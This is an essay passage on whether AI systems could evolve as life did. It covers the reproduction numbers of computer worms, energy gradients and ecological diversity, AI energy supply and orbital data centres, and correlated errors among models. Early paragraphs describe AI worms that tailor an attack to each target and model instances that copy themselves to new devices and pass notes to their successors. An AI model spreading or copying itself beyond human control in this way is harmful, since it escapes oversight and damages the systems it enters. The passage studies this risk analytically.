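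Suppose each copy of a worm leaves three successors when every machine it meets is vulnerable. If owners fix 70% of the machines, $R$ falls to 0.9 and the worm dies out. The worm can't find another way in, and it normally copies itself exactly, so it has no variants that might. A person has to write a new version to revive it.

Computer viruses changed over the years mainly because people rewrote them. Later virus writers could copy versions that had spread well, which is a form of selection, but people designed most of the new features. This history fits Boudry and Friederich's description of most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection.

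AI agents could differ because they can do some of the rewriting themselves. Guan and colleagues built a worm that devises a separate attack for each target and runs open models on the computers it has taken over. If such a worm could enter half of the machines that owners had fixed in the example above, 65% of all machines would still be vulnerable and $R$ would be 1.95. alexwasburne, a blogger with a doctorate in theoretical biology, similarly argues that self-replication is nothing new on computers, but AI models can do much more than viruses that follow simple, pre-programmed instructions.

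This flexibility requires far more memory and computing power than an ordinary virus needs. A conventional worm may spread through millions of weak devices in the time an AI worm takes to set up its first few copies. An AI worm could therefore be harder to stop with a single fix and still have a lower $R$.

### From copying to evolution

Successful copying alone is not enough for evolution. Pan and colleagues required a precise copy, and selection cannot act on identical copies, however many there are.

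Copying must also preserve changes to an AI system. In some of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent downloaded the public version of the weights instead of transferring the file it already had. A lineage that reproduced this way would lose any changes to its weights, although it could still pass on changes to its instructions.

Anthropic came closest to testing inheritance by letting instances of Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for their successors about what had worked and failed. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that success at setting up a model on a new device rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Centrum.cz gives a range of 61% to 84% for success with inherited notes. The reports describe learning that passes from one generation to the next, which belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, but they don't describe lineages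 with better notes outcompeting others.

Selection could begin if different lineages kept different notes. Suppose that set-up is the only obstacle, that every copy gets two attempts, and that two lineages start with ten copies each. One has notes that give it an 84% success rate, so its $R$ is 1.68. The other succeeds 45% of the time, so its $R$ is 0.9. After five generations, the first lineage has about 134 copies and the second has about six, so the first lineage's share has risen from 50% to 96%.

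## How did diversity help life exploit energy gradients?

Different organisms live on different sources of energy, so together they use more of the available energy than any one kind could. Some also create new sources, because one organism's waste can be another's fuel. Selection tends to leave a single winner among types that compete for the same resource, but it has left millions of species because organisms compete for many resources and none is good at using all of them.

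### Energy gradients

An energy gradient is a difference, such as in temperature, light or chemical potential, that can do work. Water behind a dam can turn a turbine only because the river below is lower, however much water there is. Ludwig Boltzmann applied this idea to life in 1886, in a passage quoted in *Life as a Manifestation of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Schneider and Kay, 1994). He argued that organisms compete for what becomes available as energy passes from the hot sun to the cold earth, not for energy itself, which is plentiful in every warm object.

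The sun's surface is about 5,800 kelvin and the earth's is about 290. The average energy of a photon, a particle of light, is proportional to the temperature of its source, so the earth emits roughly 20 photons for each one it receives. The total energy is about the same, but each outgoing photon carries too little to drive most chemical reactions. *On the origin of life in the Zinc world* describes organisms as systems that sustain themselves by turning a few high-quality portions of energy into many low-quality ones.

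An organism diverts part of this flow. A plant uses light to build sugar, then breaks the sugar down to repair its cells, grow and make seeds. Nearly all of the energy ends up as heat. According to Schneider and Kay, less than 1% of the energy that plants dissipate passes through photosynthesis, and most of the rest evaporates water. Selection affects how organisms use the energy they capture, because every feature of a cell takes energy that could have gone into growth or copying. Schavemaker and Lynch (2025) argue in *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* that whether a feature persists depends on its net contribution to fitness after accounting for the energy it uses.

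### One organism's waste as another's fuel

Cells get energy by moving electrons from one substance, the donor, to another, the acceptor. They use the energy released to make ATP, a molecule that powers most of their work. *Bioenergetics evolution* explains that the environment has to provide both substances, so the possible ways of living changed as the earth's chemistry did.

The biologist Olivia Judson divides the history of life into five epochs by source of energy: geochemical energy, sunlight, oxygen, flesh and fire. The earliest cells may have lived on carbon dioxide and hydrogen, which forms when water reacts with rock. *Physiology, phylogeny, early evolution, and GAPDH* argues that reactions between these two gases could have powered the first energy-storing chemistry. Photosynthesis then let life use sunlight. One group of bacteria evolved to take electrons from water, which was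 available almost everywhere, and gave off oxygen as waste.

Oxygen was poisonous to many existing microbes, but it is an excellent electron acceptor. A cell gets about 30 molecules of ATP from a molecule of glucose if it uses oxygen, but only two by fermentation. According to *The Impact of Oxygen on Metabolic Evolution*, simulations of metabolism suggest that oxygen made over 1,000 more reactions possible. *Limited Influence of Oxygen on the Evolution of Chemical Diversity* disputes how much oxygen changed the variety of chemicals that organisms make, though the gain in energy is well established. Organisms that breathe oxygen release carbon dioxide and water, which plants use again.

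Only geochemical energy and sunlight reach life from outside. Animals that eat other organisms, and people who burn wood, use energy that plants have already captured. Judson points out in her abstract, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, that no category of energy source has disappeared, so the range has expanded. Older organisms could persist wherever their energy sources did, so newer ones did not have to replace them. Communities at deep-sea vents still live on energy from the sea floor. Schneider and Kay report that life there is most abundant where the chemical and temperature gradients are greatest.

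### Competitive exclusion

Suppose two microbes live on the same sugar. Kind A's births match its deaths when the water holds 2 units of sugar, and kind B's do when it holds 3. Both multiply at first, using up the sugar. Once the sugar falls below 3 units, B declines while A keeps growing. A brings the sugar down to 2 units and keeps it there, so B dies out. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, after the title of a 1960 article by Garrett Hardin.

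Consumer-resource models extend the argument to many species and resources. Let $n_i$ be the size of species $i$, $R_\alpha$ the amount of resource $\alpha$, $c_{i\alpha}$ the rate at which species $i$ gains from that resource, and $m_i$ its running costs. Then

$$\frac{dn_i}{dt}=n_i\Big(\sum_\alpha c_{i\alpha}R_\alpha-m_i\Big).$$

If the populations settle down, the bracket must be zero for every species that survives. Each survivor therefore adds an equation that the resource levels must satisfy, which is why *Effect of resource dynamics on species packing in diverse ecosystems* (2019) treats species as constraints on those levels. Three species living on two resources would give three equations in two unknowns, which generally have no solution, so the number of surviving species can't normally exceed the number of resources. Robert Armstrong and Richard McGehee showed around 1980 that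 more species can coexist if their populations keep fluctuating instead of settling down.

The limit allows many species to coexist but doesn't guarantee that they will. A species that was better than all others at using every resource would still exclude the rest. Trade-offs prevent this, because a cell can make only so much protein, and making enzymes for one food leaves less protein for the others. In 2017 Anna Posfai, Thibaud Taillefumier and Ned Wingreen studied a model in which every species has the same total budget $E$ to divide among its $c_{i\alpha}$, and the same maintenance requirement $m$. If all resources are equally abundant at level $R$, the bracket becomes $ER-m$ for every species. All species then stop growing at the same resource level, so any number can coexist, provided that their combined consumption keeps the resources equally abundant.

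Exactly equal budgets are unlikely in nature. *Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem* (2019) reports that diversity depends heavily on how strict the trade-offs are, and that nobody knows how strict they are in real microbes. If some species get more growth than others from the same food, diversity will probably fall.

### Specialists and generalists

A hypothetical example shows how specialization can increase the total energy captured. Two gradients each supply 100 units a day, and any energy not captured is lost. A population of generalists captures 50% of both, for a total of 100 units a day. Two populations of specialists, each capturing 80% of one gradient, capture a total of 160.

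Specialists spread because of how much energy each type leaves unused, not because of the higher total, which benefits no individual. Suppose that an individual collects energy in proportion to the amount left over, that all individuals use the same amount of energy to stay alive, and that a specialist breaks even when 20 units are left on its gradient. Generalists break even when 100 units are left across both gradients. A specialist that arrives among generalists finds 50 units left on its gradient, far more than the 20 it needs, so specialists multiply.

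| Types present | Captured from gradient 1 | Captured from gradient 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Generalists and the first specialist | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Both specialists | 80 | 80 | 160 |

The first specialist takes over most of gradient 1. The generalists then decline until 80 units go unused on gradient 2, and total energy capture is the same as before. Capture rises only when the second specialist appears and uses more of gradient 2. The generalists then die out because they need 100 units and only 40 are left over. Neither specialist can displace the other because each does better when it is rare and its gradient is less crowded. This is an example of frequency dependence.

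The first specialist can even lower the total energy captured. Suppose each generalist collects energy twice as readily from gradient 1 as from gradient 2, and the generalists initially capture two-thirds of the first and half of the second. Adding the first specialist would then reduce the total from about 117 units to 103.

The specialists' advantage disappears if generalists can capture 80% of both gradients. The generalists would then break even with 40 units left over in total, the same as the specialists, so neither could displace the other. At 85%, the generalists would leave only 15 units on each gradient, and the specialists would starve. Generalists also do better if one gradient sometimes fails, since a specialist has nothing else to live on. In this example, diversity increases energy use only because of the assumed trade-off.

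### Grassland experiments

To test whether diverse communities produce more, ecologists have sown plots with different numbers of plant species. In 1999, Andy Hector and colleagues found that productivity fell as the number of species fell, across eight sites in Europe. David Tilman's group in Minnesota reported in 2001 that plots with 16 species reached 2.7 times the biomass of plots with one. *Plant-soil feedbacks help explain biodiversity-productivity relationships* reports that in a later experiment, plots with one species had 55.6 grams of plant matter per square metre after four years, while plots with 16 had 187.3.

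Researchers disputed what caused the first results. The species might complement each other, for example by drawing water from different depths. But a plot with 16 randomly chosen species is also more likely than a plot with fewer to contain a very productive one, which could take over and raise the yield by itself. *Using Plant Functional Traits to Explain Diversity–Productivity Relationships* calls this the sampling effect.

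In 2001 Michel Loreau and Hector published a way to separate the two, which *Mechanisms of Invasion Resistance of Aquatic Plant Communities* sets out. Let $M$ be a species' yield when it grows alone, and let $\Delta RY$ be the fraction of that yield it reaches in the mixture, minus the fraction expected from its share of the mixture. For a mixture of $N$ species, the difference between the actual and expected yield is

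$$\Delta Y = N\,\overline{\Delta RY}\;\overline{M} + N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta RY, M).$$

The first term is the complementarity effect, which is positive if species on average do better in the mixture than expected. The second is the selection effect, which is a covariance, like the selection term in the Price equation. It is positive if the species that gain most in the mixture are those that yield most when grown alone.

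Suppose species A yields 100 when grown alone and species B yields 200. If a plot is sown half with each, A should yield 50 and B 100, for a total of 150.

| Yield of A | Yield of B | Total | Complementarity effect | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 110 | 190 | +52.5 | −12.5 |
| 20 | 160 | 180 | 0 | +30 |

Both mixtures yield more than the expected 150. The mixture in the first row does so because its species share the plot well, and the one in the second row because B dominates the plot. Neither matches the 200 that B would have yielded alone. A positive diversity effect means that a mixture yields more than the average of its species grown alone, but not necessarily more than the best of them.

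Complementarity was the larger effect in the field. In the experiment with 187.3 grams, it added 172.5 grams per square metre in the 16-species plots, while the selection effect subtracted 40.8. *Biodiversity effects under climate extremes intensify with aridity in grasslands* also found that complementarity was larger across many grassland and forest sites, while selection effects were positive in some experiments and negative in others. *Interspecific Neighbor Interactions Promote the Positive Diversity-Productivity Relationship in Experimental Grassland Communities* adds that selection effects often weaken over time. *Plant diversity effects on grassland productivity are robust* compared 16 experiments and found that neither extra nutrients nor drought changed the overall relationship between diversity and productivity.

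These experiments support part of the specialist example by showing that species can use a shared environment more fully together. But complementarity also includes benefits unrelated to dividing up resources, such as protection from pests and diseases that attack one species. Researchers also chose the mixtures, so the experiments don't show selection producing the diversity. Experiments with evolving bacteria come closer to showing this. *Synthetic Denitrifying Communities Reveal a Positive and Dynamic Biodiversity-Ecosystem Functioning Relationship* reports that complementarity increased as bacterial communities evolved, though less in communities that were already diverse.

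### Lotka and maximum power

Several scientists have made the stronger claim that life as a whole tends to use as much energy as it can. In 1922 the biophysicist Alfred Lotka derived a version of this claim from natural selection in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*. If organisms leave some available energy unused, a type that can use it will multiply and increase the total flow of energy through life. A type that grows and turns over faster will do the same. Lotka wrote that if people learned to grow two crops a year instead of one, the same fields could feed twice the population without holding more plant matter at any time. He concluded that selection tends to make the flow of energy "a maximum, so far as compatible with the constraints".

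Later summaries often drop Lotka's conditions. His argument holds only while unused energy and matter remain. When the supply is fixed, the organism that uses its energy most economically has the advantage. He also warned that selection can only favour types that arise, so a law of selection isn't automatically a law of evolution, though he thought suitable types would probably arise sooner or later. He admitted that he had not established what "compatible with the constraints" means. This makes the principle hard to test, because any shortfall could be blamed on a constraint.

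Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton developed the idea into the maximum power principle (Hall and McWhirter, 2023, *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*). Power is energy per unit of time, and maximum power differs from maximum efficiency. Suppose that a process turns a fraction $\eta$ of its energy into useful work and runs at a rate proportional to $1-\eta$, so that it slows down as it becomes more efficient. Useful power is then proportional to $\eta(1-\eta)$, which is highest at 50% efficiency and zero at 100%, where the process would take forever.

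Bettencourt's *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* says that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Physics does require organisms to obtain available energy, but it doesn't guarantee that those obtaining the most will leave the most copies, because they might waste it or take greater risks to get it. Whether they leave the most copies depends on biology, and Lotka himself specified energy used in ways that help preserve the species.

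### The second law and entropy production

Schneider and Kay instead tried to show that a tendency to use energy follows from thermodynamics. The usual second law holds that the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, never decreases. They proposed restating the law to say that as systems move away from equilibrium, "they will utilize all avenues available to counter the applied gradients". On this view, life exists as another way of degrading sunlight, and diverse ecosystems provide more ways to do so.

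One of their illustrations is a toy made of two soda bottles joined end to end. Water takes about six minutes to drain from the upper bottle, but if someone gives the bottles a slight spin, a whirlpool forms and the water drains in about 11 seconds. An organised structure can therefore use up a gradient faster than disorganised flow. But the toy is also evidence against the restated law, because the water drains slowly until someone spins the bottles. Similarly, a dry log can lie in air for years without burning, even though fire would release its energy in an hour, because the second law fixes the direction of change but not its speed.

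Schneider and Kay's main field evidence comes from aerial measurements of surface temperature in Oregon. A quarry was at 50.7°C and turned 62% of the net incoming sunlight into heat, evaporation and other non-radiated forms. A 400-year-old forest was at 24.7°C and turned 90% into those forms. More mature forests were cooler, as they had predicted, although a recently cleared site was slightly hotter than the quarry. This pattern doesn't show why forests mature, because trees with more leaves and deeper roots could outcompete others for light and water and cool the ground as a side effect. Bare rock also degrades sunlight very effectively. If each surface gave off its heat at its own temperature, the forest would produce only about 9% more entropy than the quarry per unit of sunlight absorbed, though it absorbed 40% more sunlight.

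Schneider and Kay say their restated second law is necessary but not sufficient for life, and they accept that survival matters as much as dissipation. Elsewhere they use wording that their measurements don't support, describing dissipation as life's goal and suggesting that the second law may be life's "final cause", Aristotle's term for a purpose.

The related principle of maximum entropy production is the conjecture that a system with several possible steady states will adopt the one that produces entropy fastest. Garth Paltridge suggested in 1979 that the earth's climate behaves this way, and *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* applies the principle to the major transitions in the history of life, starting with cells that lived on chemical energy. The principle has no general proof. Roderick Dewar published a derivation in 2005, but Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph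 Linsker found an error in 2007 that invalidates it for systems far from equilibrium, which include all living things. Ilya Prigogine proved that steady states close to equilibrium produce entropy as slowly as their constraints allow. Schneider and Kay themselves concluded that convection in a heated fluid, a standard example of self-organisation, does not follow maximum entropy production.

Lotka's argument doesn't supply the missing proof. *What did Lotka really say?* finds that his principle matches maximum entropy production only under strict additional conditions. A rise in energy use over the history of life doesn't confirm the entropy principle, because selection could produce the same rise.

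### England's dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England obtained a more rigorous result in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012). Suppose that a system in contact with surroundings at temperature $T$ can change from state I to state II and back. With $\Delta Q$ for the average heat it releases on the way to II, $\Delta S_{\text{int}}$ for the change in its own entropy, $k$ for Boltzmann's constant and $\pi$ for the probability of each change in a given time,

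$$\frac{\Delta Q}{kT}+\frac{\Delta S_{\text{int}}}{k}\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\pi(\mathrm{I}\to\mathrm{II})}{\pi(\mathrm{II}\to\mathrm{I})}.$$

The harder a change is to reverse, the more heat or internal entropy it must produce. If a molecule copies itself in an hour and a copy takes four years to revert to its building blocks, the ratio of the two times is about 35,000 and the right-hand side of the inequality is 10.5. If a copy lasts 30 million years, the right-hand side is about 26. *Stochastic energetics and thermodynamics at small scales* (2019) reports that England used such a calculation to compare RNA with the much more durable DNA. The inequality sets a minimum for the heat and internal entropy that copying produces, but it doesn't imply that a replicator that releases more heat makes more copies.

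Dissipative adaptation is England's more speculative proposal. When an outside force keeps driving a collection of particles, some arrangements absorb more work from it than others. A change that absorbs work and releases it as heat is hard to undo, so over time the particles may end up in arrangements that look adapted to the force. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) stresses that this requires neither copying nor heredity. It would therefore be a source of order separate from natural selection.

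*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) explains the main objection. If the arrangements have equal energy, a path that releases heat $\Delta Q$ is $e^{\Delta Q/kT}$ times as probable as its reversal. With $\Delta Q = 10kT$, the factor is about 22,000. But this ratio compares a path only with its reversal, not with other paths from the same starting point. Suppose the path that releases $10kT$ has a probability of one in a million, while another releases only $1kT$ and has a probability of one in ten. The system is 100,000 times as likely to take the second path, although it dissipates less.

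### Energy use as a result of selection

Biologists are still debating whether selection favours high energy use. *Life, Death and Energy* (Brown, 2024) argues that higher metabolic power has no inherent advantage. Under its "equal fitness paradigm", parents of every species in a steady population just replace themselves, whether their lives are fast and short or slow and long. *Energetics and evolutionary fitness* (Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine, 2025) replies that this paradigm applies only where the energy supply is constant, and that the fossil record shows organisms gaining access to more energy over time. *Reply to Burger et al* (Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine, 2026) adds that species with little power survive because powerful ones can't eliminate them, not because power is no advantage.

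The replicator equation resolves part of this dispute. At equilibrium, all the remaining types have equal fitness, just as Hawks and Doves do once their shares have settled. But we can't infer from this which traits did better on the way there, or what will happen when a new source of energy appears. Vermeij and colleagues make a stronger case about long-term change, though we would also expect total energy use to rise if evolution merely added new ways of living to the old ones.

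The direction of selection can also differ over short distances. Pettersen, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Metabolic rate, context‐dependent selection, and the competition‐colonization trade‐off*, measured selection on a marine invertebrate in the wild. Selection favoured a higher metabolism at sites with competing species than at sites without them, even when the sites were only a few centimetres apart.

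Bacterial spores are the clearest evidence that selection doesn't inherently favor using energy. When food runs short, some bacteria form a spore, a dormant cell with a tough coat. *When energy is scarce, evolution selects dormancy* (Kempes, 2026) reports that the spore life cycle takes about 10% of a cell's energy budget, and that most of the burden is the growth the cell gives up. An active cell uses energy every day to maintain itself, so forming a spore is better when the shortage lasts long enough that maintenance would take more energy than the spore. If a spore takes as much energy as ten days of maintenance, it is the better choice in any shortage longer than ten days. Spores can survive for around 10,000 years, and their lineage outlasts competitors that kept using energy until they starved.

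## Would AI systems diversify as life did?

AI systems have diversified by size, task and hardware, but not by energy source as life did. A plant living on sunlight needs different chemistry from a deep-sea bacterium living on minerals. An AI model runs the same way whether its electricity comes from gas, wind or uranium, so a new energy source does not by itself create a niche for a new kind of AI.

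### How AI systems get energy now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW), and 1.5% of world electricity demand by the IEA's estimate. The figure covers all computing in data centres, not only AI. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA, in its latest outlook from November 2026, expects data centres to use 1,000 TWh in 2030, an average of 114 GW.

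Photosynthesis stores far more energy than data centres use. In 1998 Christopher Field and colleagues estimated that plants and plankton add about 105 billion tonnes of carbon a year to living matter. If each kilogram of that carbon stores about 39 megajoules, as it does in sugar, photosynthesis stores energy at an average rate of about 130,000 GW, more than 2,000 times what data centres use. If data centres' energy use kept growing at 2025's rate of 17% a year, it would take almost 50 years to reach that level, which is over six times what humanity uses today.

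People generate this electricity and decide where it goes. Contracts for renewable power cover nearly half of commercial data centres' demand, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the IEA's outlook. By August 2026, developers in the United States had planned about 180 GW of gas-fired plants for data centres. Few of these will run soon, because gas turbines are scarce. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply only 15–27 GW worldwide by 2030.

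### Energy sources that life cannot use

Machines can use some energy gradients that organisms cannot. No known organism runs on nuclear fission, although some bacteria deep underground live on hydrogen that natural radioactivity releases from water. Splitting one gram of uranium-235 releases about 82 gigajoules. Converting a typical one-third of the heat to electricity, power stations could supply all the data centres of 2025 by splitting roughly 180 kilograms a day.

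No known organism grows in the vacuum of space, where sunlight is stronger and, in some orbits, almost continuous. Google estimates that a solar panel there can produce up to eight times as much energy as on Earth, according to BestMediaInfo's *Google Project Suncatcher brings AI data centres to space*. This is plausible, because sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, while a site on the ground might average 170 after accounting for nights, clouds and low sun.

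On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre satellites*. Each would generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, so a million would generate up to 250 gigawatts.

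| | Power (GW) |
|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 average | 55 |
| Data centres, 2030 average (IEA projection) | 114 |
| One million SpaceX satellites at peak | 250 |
| All human energy use | about 20,000 |
| Photosynthesis | about 130,000 |

SpaceX has authorisation for the constellation but may not be able to build it. The company has just over 11,000 satellites in orbit now. Mathur reports in *Data centres in space?* that it must launch 100,000 of the new ones by November 2035 and half of the total by November 2038. Amazon, a competitor, has suggested that reaching the full number could take centuries.

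Estimates of when computing in orbit will pay also differ widely. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as predicting in October 2025 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. Google estimates that it will take until around 2035, and only if launch prices fall to roughly $200 per kilogram. The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts current launch prices at $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram.

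A machine in orbit also has to radiate its waste heat, because there is no air or water to carry it away. According to New Atlas, SpaceX's design has 110 square metres of double-sided radiator. If both sides radiate perfectly, they must be at about 100°C to shed 250 kilowatts, which is much hotter than the coolant in most data centres on Earth. The satellites may therefore run below their peak power most of the time.

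AI hardware in orbit is still experimental. Google's first prototype satellite, launched in October 2026, has run the company's Gemma 4 model and sent back a haiku. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) reports that the satellite generates up to one kilowatt and can run only one of its four AI chips at a time, for about 20 minutes.

### Manufacturing independence

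A bacterium uses some of the energy it captures to build more bacteria, including the enzymes that capture energy. An AI system can copy its weights but not the chip it runs on, the solar panel that powers the chip or the factory that makes either. People run the supply chains that equip and power data centres. The IEA outlook lists advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment as the main bottlenecks, and slides from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) add gas turbines, transformers and grid connections.

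To become independent of people, a population of machines would need to mine and refine materials, make chips and power equipment, assemble and repair everything, and build the tools for all these jobs. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that such a system can make. In 1980 a NASA study group designed an automated lunar factory that would build copies of itself, and closure was one of the central problems.

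Even a system with high closure cannot grow exponentially if it depends on a fixed supply of essential parts from outside. Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes and can make 96% of a copy of itself. Each new factory then needs four tonnes of imported parts. If people supply 40 tonnes a year, the population can grow by at most ten factories a year, however many already exist. This growth is linear, and it stops if the supply stops. For AI systems, the imported parts would probably include chips, which weigh little but need some of the most complex factories in the world.

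Energy would be a smaller obstacle. Within a year or two, a solar panel in a sunny place usually produces as much energy as it took to make, so a machine population with complete closure could in principle double every few years.

### The case for convergence

Power stations convert different energy sources into electricity, which is interchangeable whatever its source. Each turbine, reactor or solar panel is built for a particular source, so the AI systems that use the electricity don't need to specialize in one. If AI systems competed only for electricity, competitive exclusion would leave the one that made the most copies per unit of electricity.

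A company that has trained a general model can also reuse it cheaply as a translator or a programmer by changing its instructions, whereas a species needs many generations to adapt to a new niche. Techniques spread between AI lineages too, so a specialized model's advantage may not last long enough to support a separate lineage.

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked more than 70 language models open-ended questions, such as requests for a metaphor about time, and measured how similar the answers were. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored the similarity between lists, with a score of 1 for identical meaning. When one model answered the same question 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. For one question,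 two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

These numbers are less striking against a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with similarities between unrelated answers to different questions, which were 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. So a score near 0.7 mostly shows that two answers are about the same thing.

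Some convergence remained. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In a new test of 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither team had a usable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for startling imagery reduced the share of the most common idea, so the models can vary more than they do by default, though the number of ideas did not clearly increase.

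### Correlated errors

Shared errors are better evidence of convergence than shared correct answers, since models can agree on an answer simply because it is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers on two leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

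Comparing models' shared errors with random choice overstates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by measuring how often other models gave the same wrong answers. They tested 38 models and still found more agreement than chance would produce.

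Their study also shows which differences might matter. They compressed answers from two models together, as a zip program would, and took a small combined file as a sign that the models share patterns of writing. On a scale where 0 means chance, shared errors fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns to 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). After they controlled for meaning and capability, the rank correlation between difference in writing patterns and shared errors was a modest −0.22. It had the same sign on all ten benchmarks but was statistically clear on only four.

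Correlated errors reduce the benefit of using several models. If $k$ forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as good as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between AI models that forecast events. By this formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones (the paper puts it at 1.3).

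Kim and colleagues simulated hiring at 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had chosen applicants at random. Some of the agreement between firms is reasonable, because some people are a poor fit for the job. The rest means that several firms can reject an applicant because of the same mistake by a model.

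### The case for diversification

AI systems compete for buyers as well as electricity, and buyers want different things. In the consumer-resource model, each kind of task can act as a separate resource, so more than one kind of system can coexist if none is best at everything.

Distance creates one such trade-off. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a car that queries a model in a data centre 5,000 kilometres away waits at least 50 milliseconds for a reply, not counting the model's computing time. In 50 milliseconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 1.5 metres. A smaller model in the car can answer sooner, and it still works when the connection fails.

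Orbit could create another. Radiation sometimes flips bits in a chip's memory, and Google's ground tests suggested that this would matter little for running a model but more for training one. Satellites might therefore run models that companies train on Earth. The Vanguard USA report adds that SpaceX's satellites will orbit too far apart to share large computations effectively, while Google plans to fly satellites in close formation to make this possible. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading small groups of chips between a layer of solar cells and a radiator, a design that would be a poor choice for a building on Earth.

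Diversity also protects against shared failure. If every system runs the same model, one flaw can disable or corrupt them all. Ecologists distinguish between species that do different jobs and species that do the same job but respond differently to a shock, and Tieman and Markou apply this distinction to AI. A medical model and a programming model built on the same weights do different jobs, but a flaw in the weights could affect both. To be protected, a population needs models that do the same job but fail in different ways.

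Selection does not reliably preserve that kind of diversity. Suppose two designs start with equal shares and one has a fitness 5% higher. After 100 generations, the fitter design has 99% of the population. If someone then finds a fatal flaw in it, almost everything fails. Lacking that flaw did not help the other design keep its share, because the flaw had not mattered until then. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that something similar can happen through sensible choices. Each decision-maker may do best by adopting the same scoring rule, yet together they can do worse than with noisier, independent judgements. Many tasks allow equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but standard training often fails to produce them unless developers try to.

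A company can store the weights of a model it no longer runs and restore it years later, a protection that species lack. The archive only helps, however, if it includes a model without the flaw that the models in use share.

### Small and specialised models

Specialised models beat general ones in some direct comparisons and lose in others. In 2023 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft compared GPT-4, a general model, with Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. With carefully designed prompts, GPT-4 answered 90.2% of questions on a medical licensing benchmark correctly, while Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%. *LoRA Land* (2024) reported the opposite on narrower work. It fine-tuned ten small open models for each of 31 tasks, and the resulting models beat GPT-4 by ten points on average, though GPT-4 stayed ahead on some broad tasks such as programming.

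These models are now old and their exact scores no longer matter much, but the two results are compatible. A better general model can overtake an older specialist, and fine-tuning is still worthwhile when a task is narrow and someone has good examples of it. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia researchers, argues on economic grounds that a large model is wasteful for the few simple operations that agents mostly repeat.

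Small models can stay in use because they are cheaper, even if large ones are better at everything. Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per task and succeeds at 80% of tasks, while a large model costs 20 and always succeeds. If failures are easy to recognise, trying the small model first and sending only its failures to the large one costs an average of 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 per task, instead of 20. This remains cheaper than using the large model alone until the large model's price falls below 1.25. The IEA reports that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text, so matching the system to the task can save a lot.

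This gives a population of models that differ in size but perhaps share the same weaknesses. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones or start from the same open weights. The count of 1.86 million models in the Hugging Face family study therefore overstates the number of independent designs.

### The thermodynamic claim of effective accelerationism

Some people expect machine intelligence to spread for a more basic reason, drawn from physics. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord, both writing under pseudonyms, published one of its earliest statements in 2022. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* claims that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy (energy that can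 do work) and turn it into entropy. It presents the growth of civilisations and intelligence as part of this process and gives biological life no special priority.

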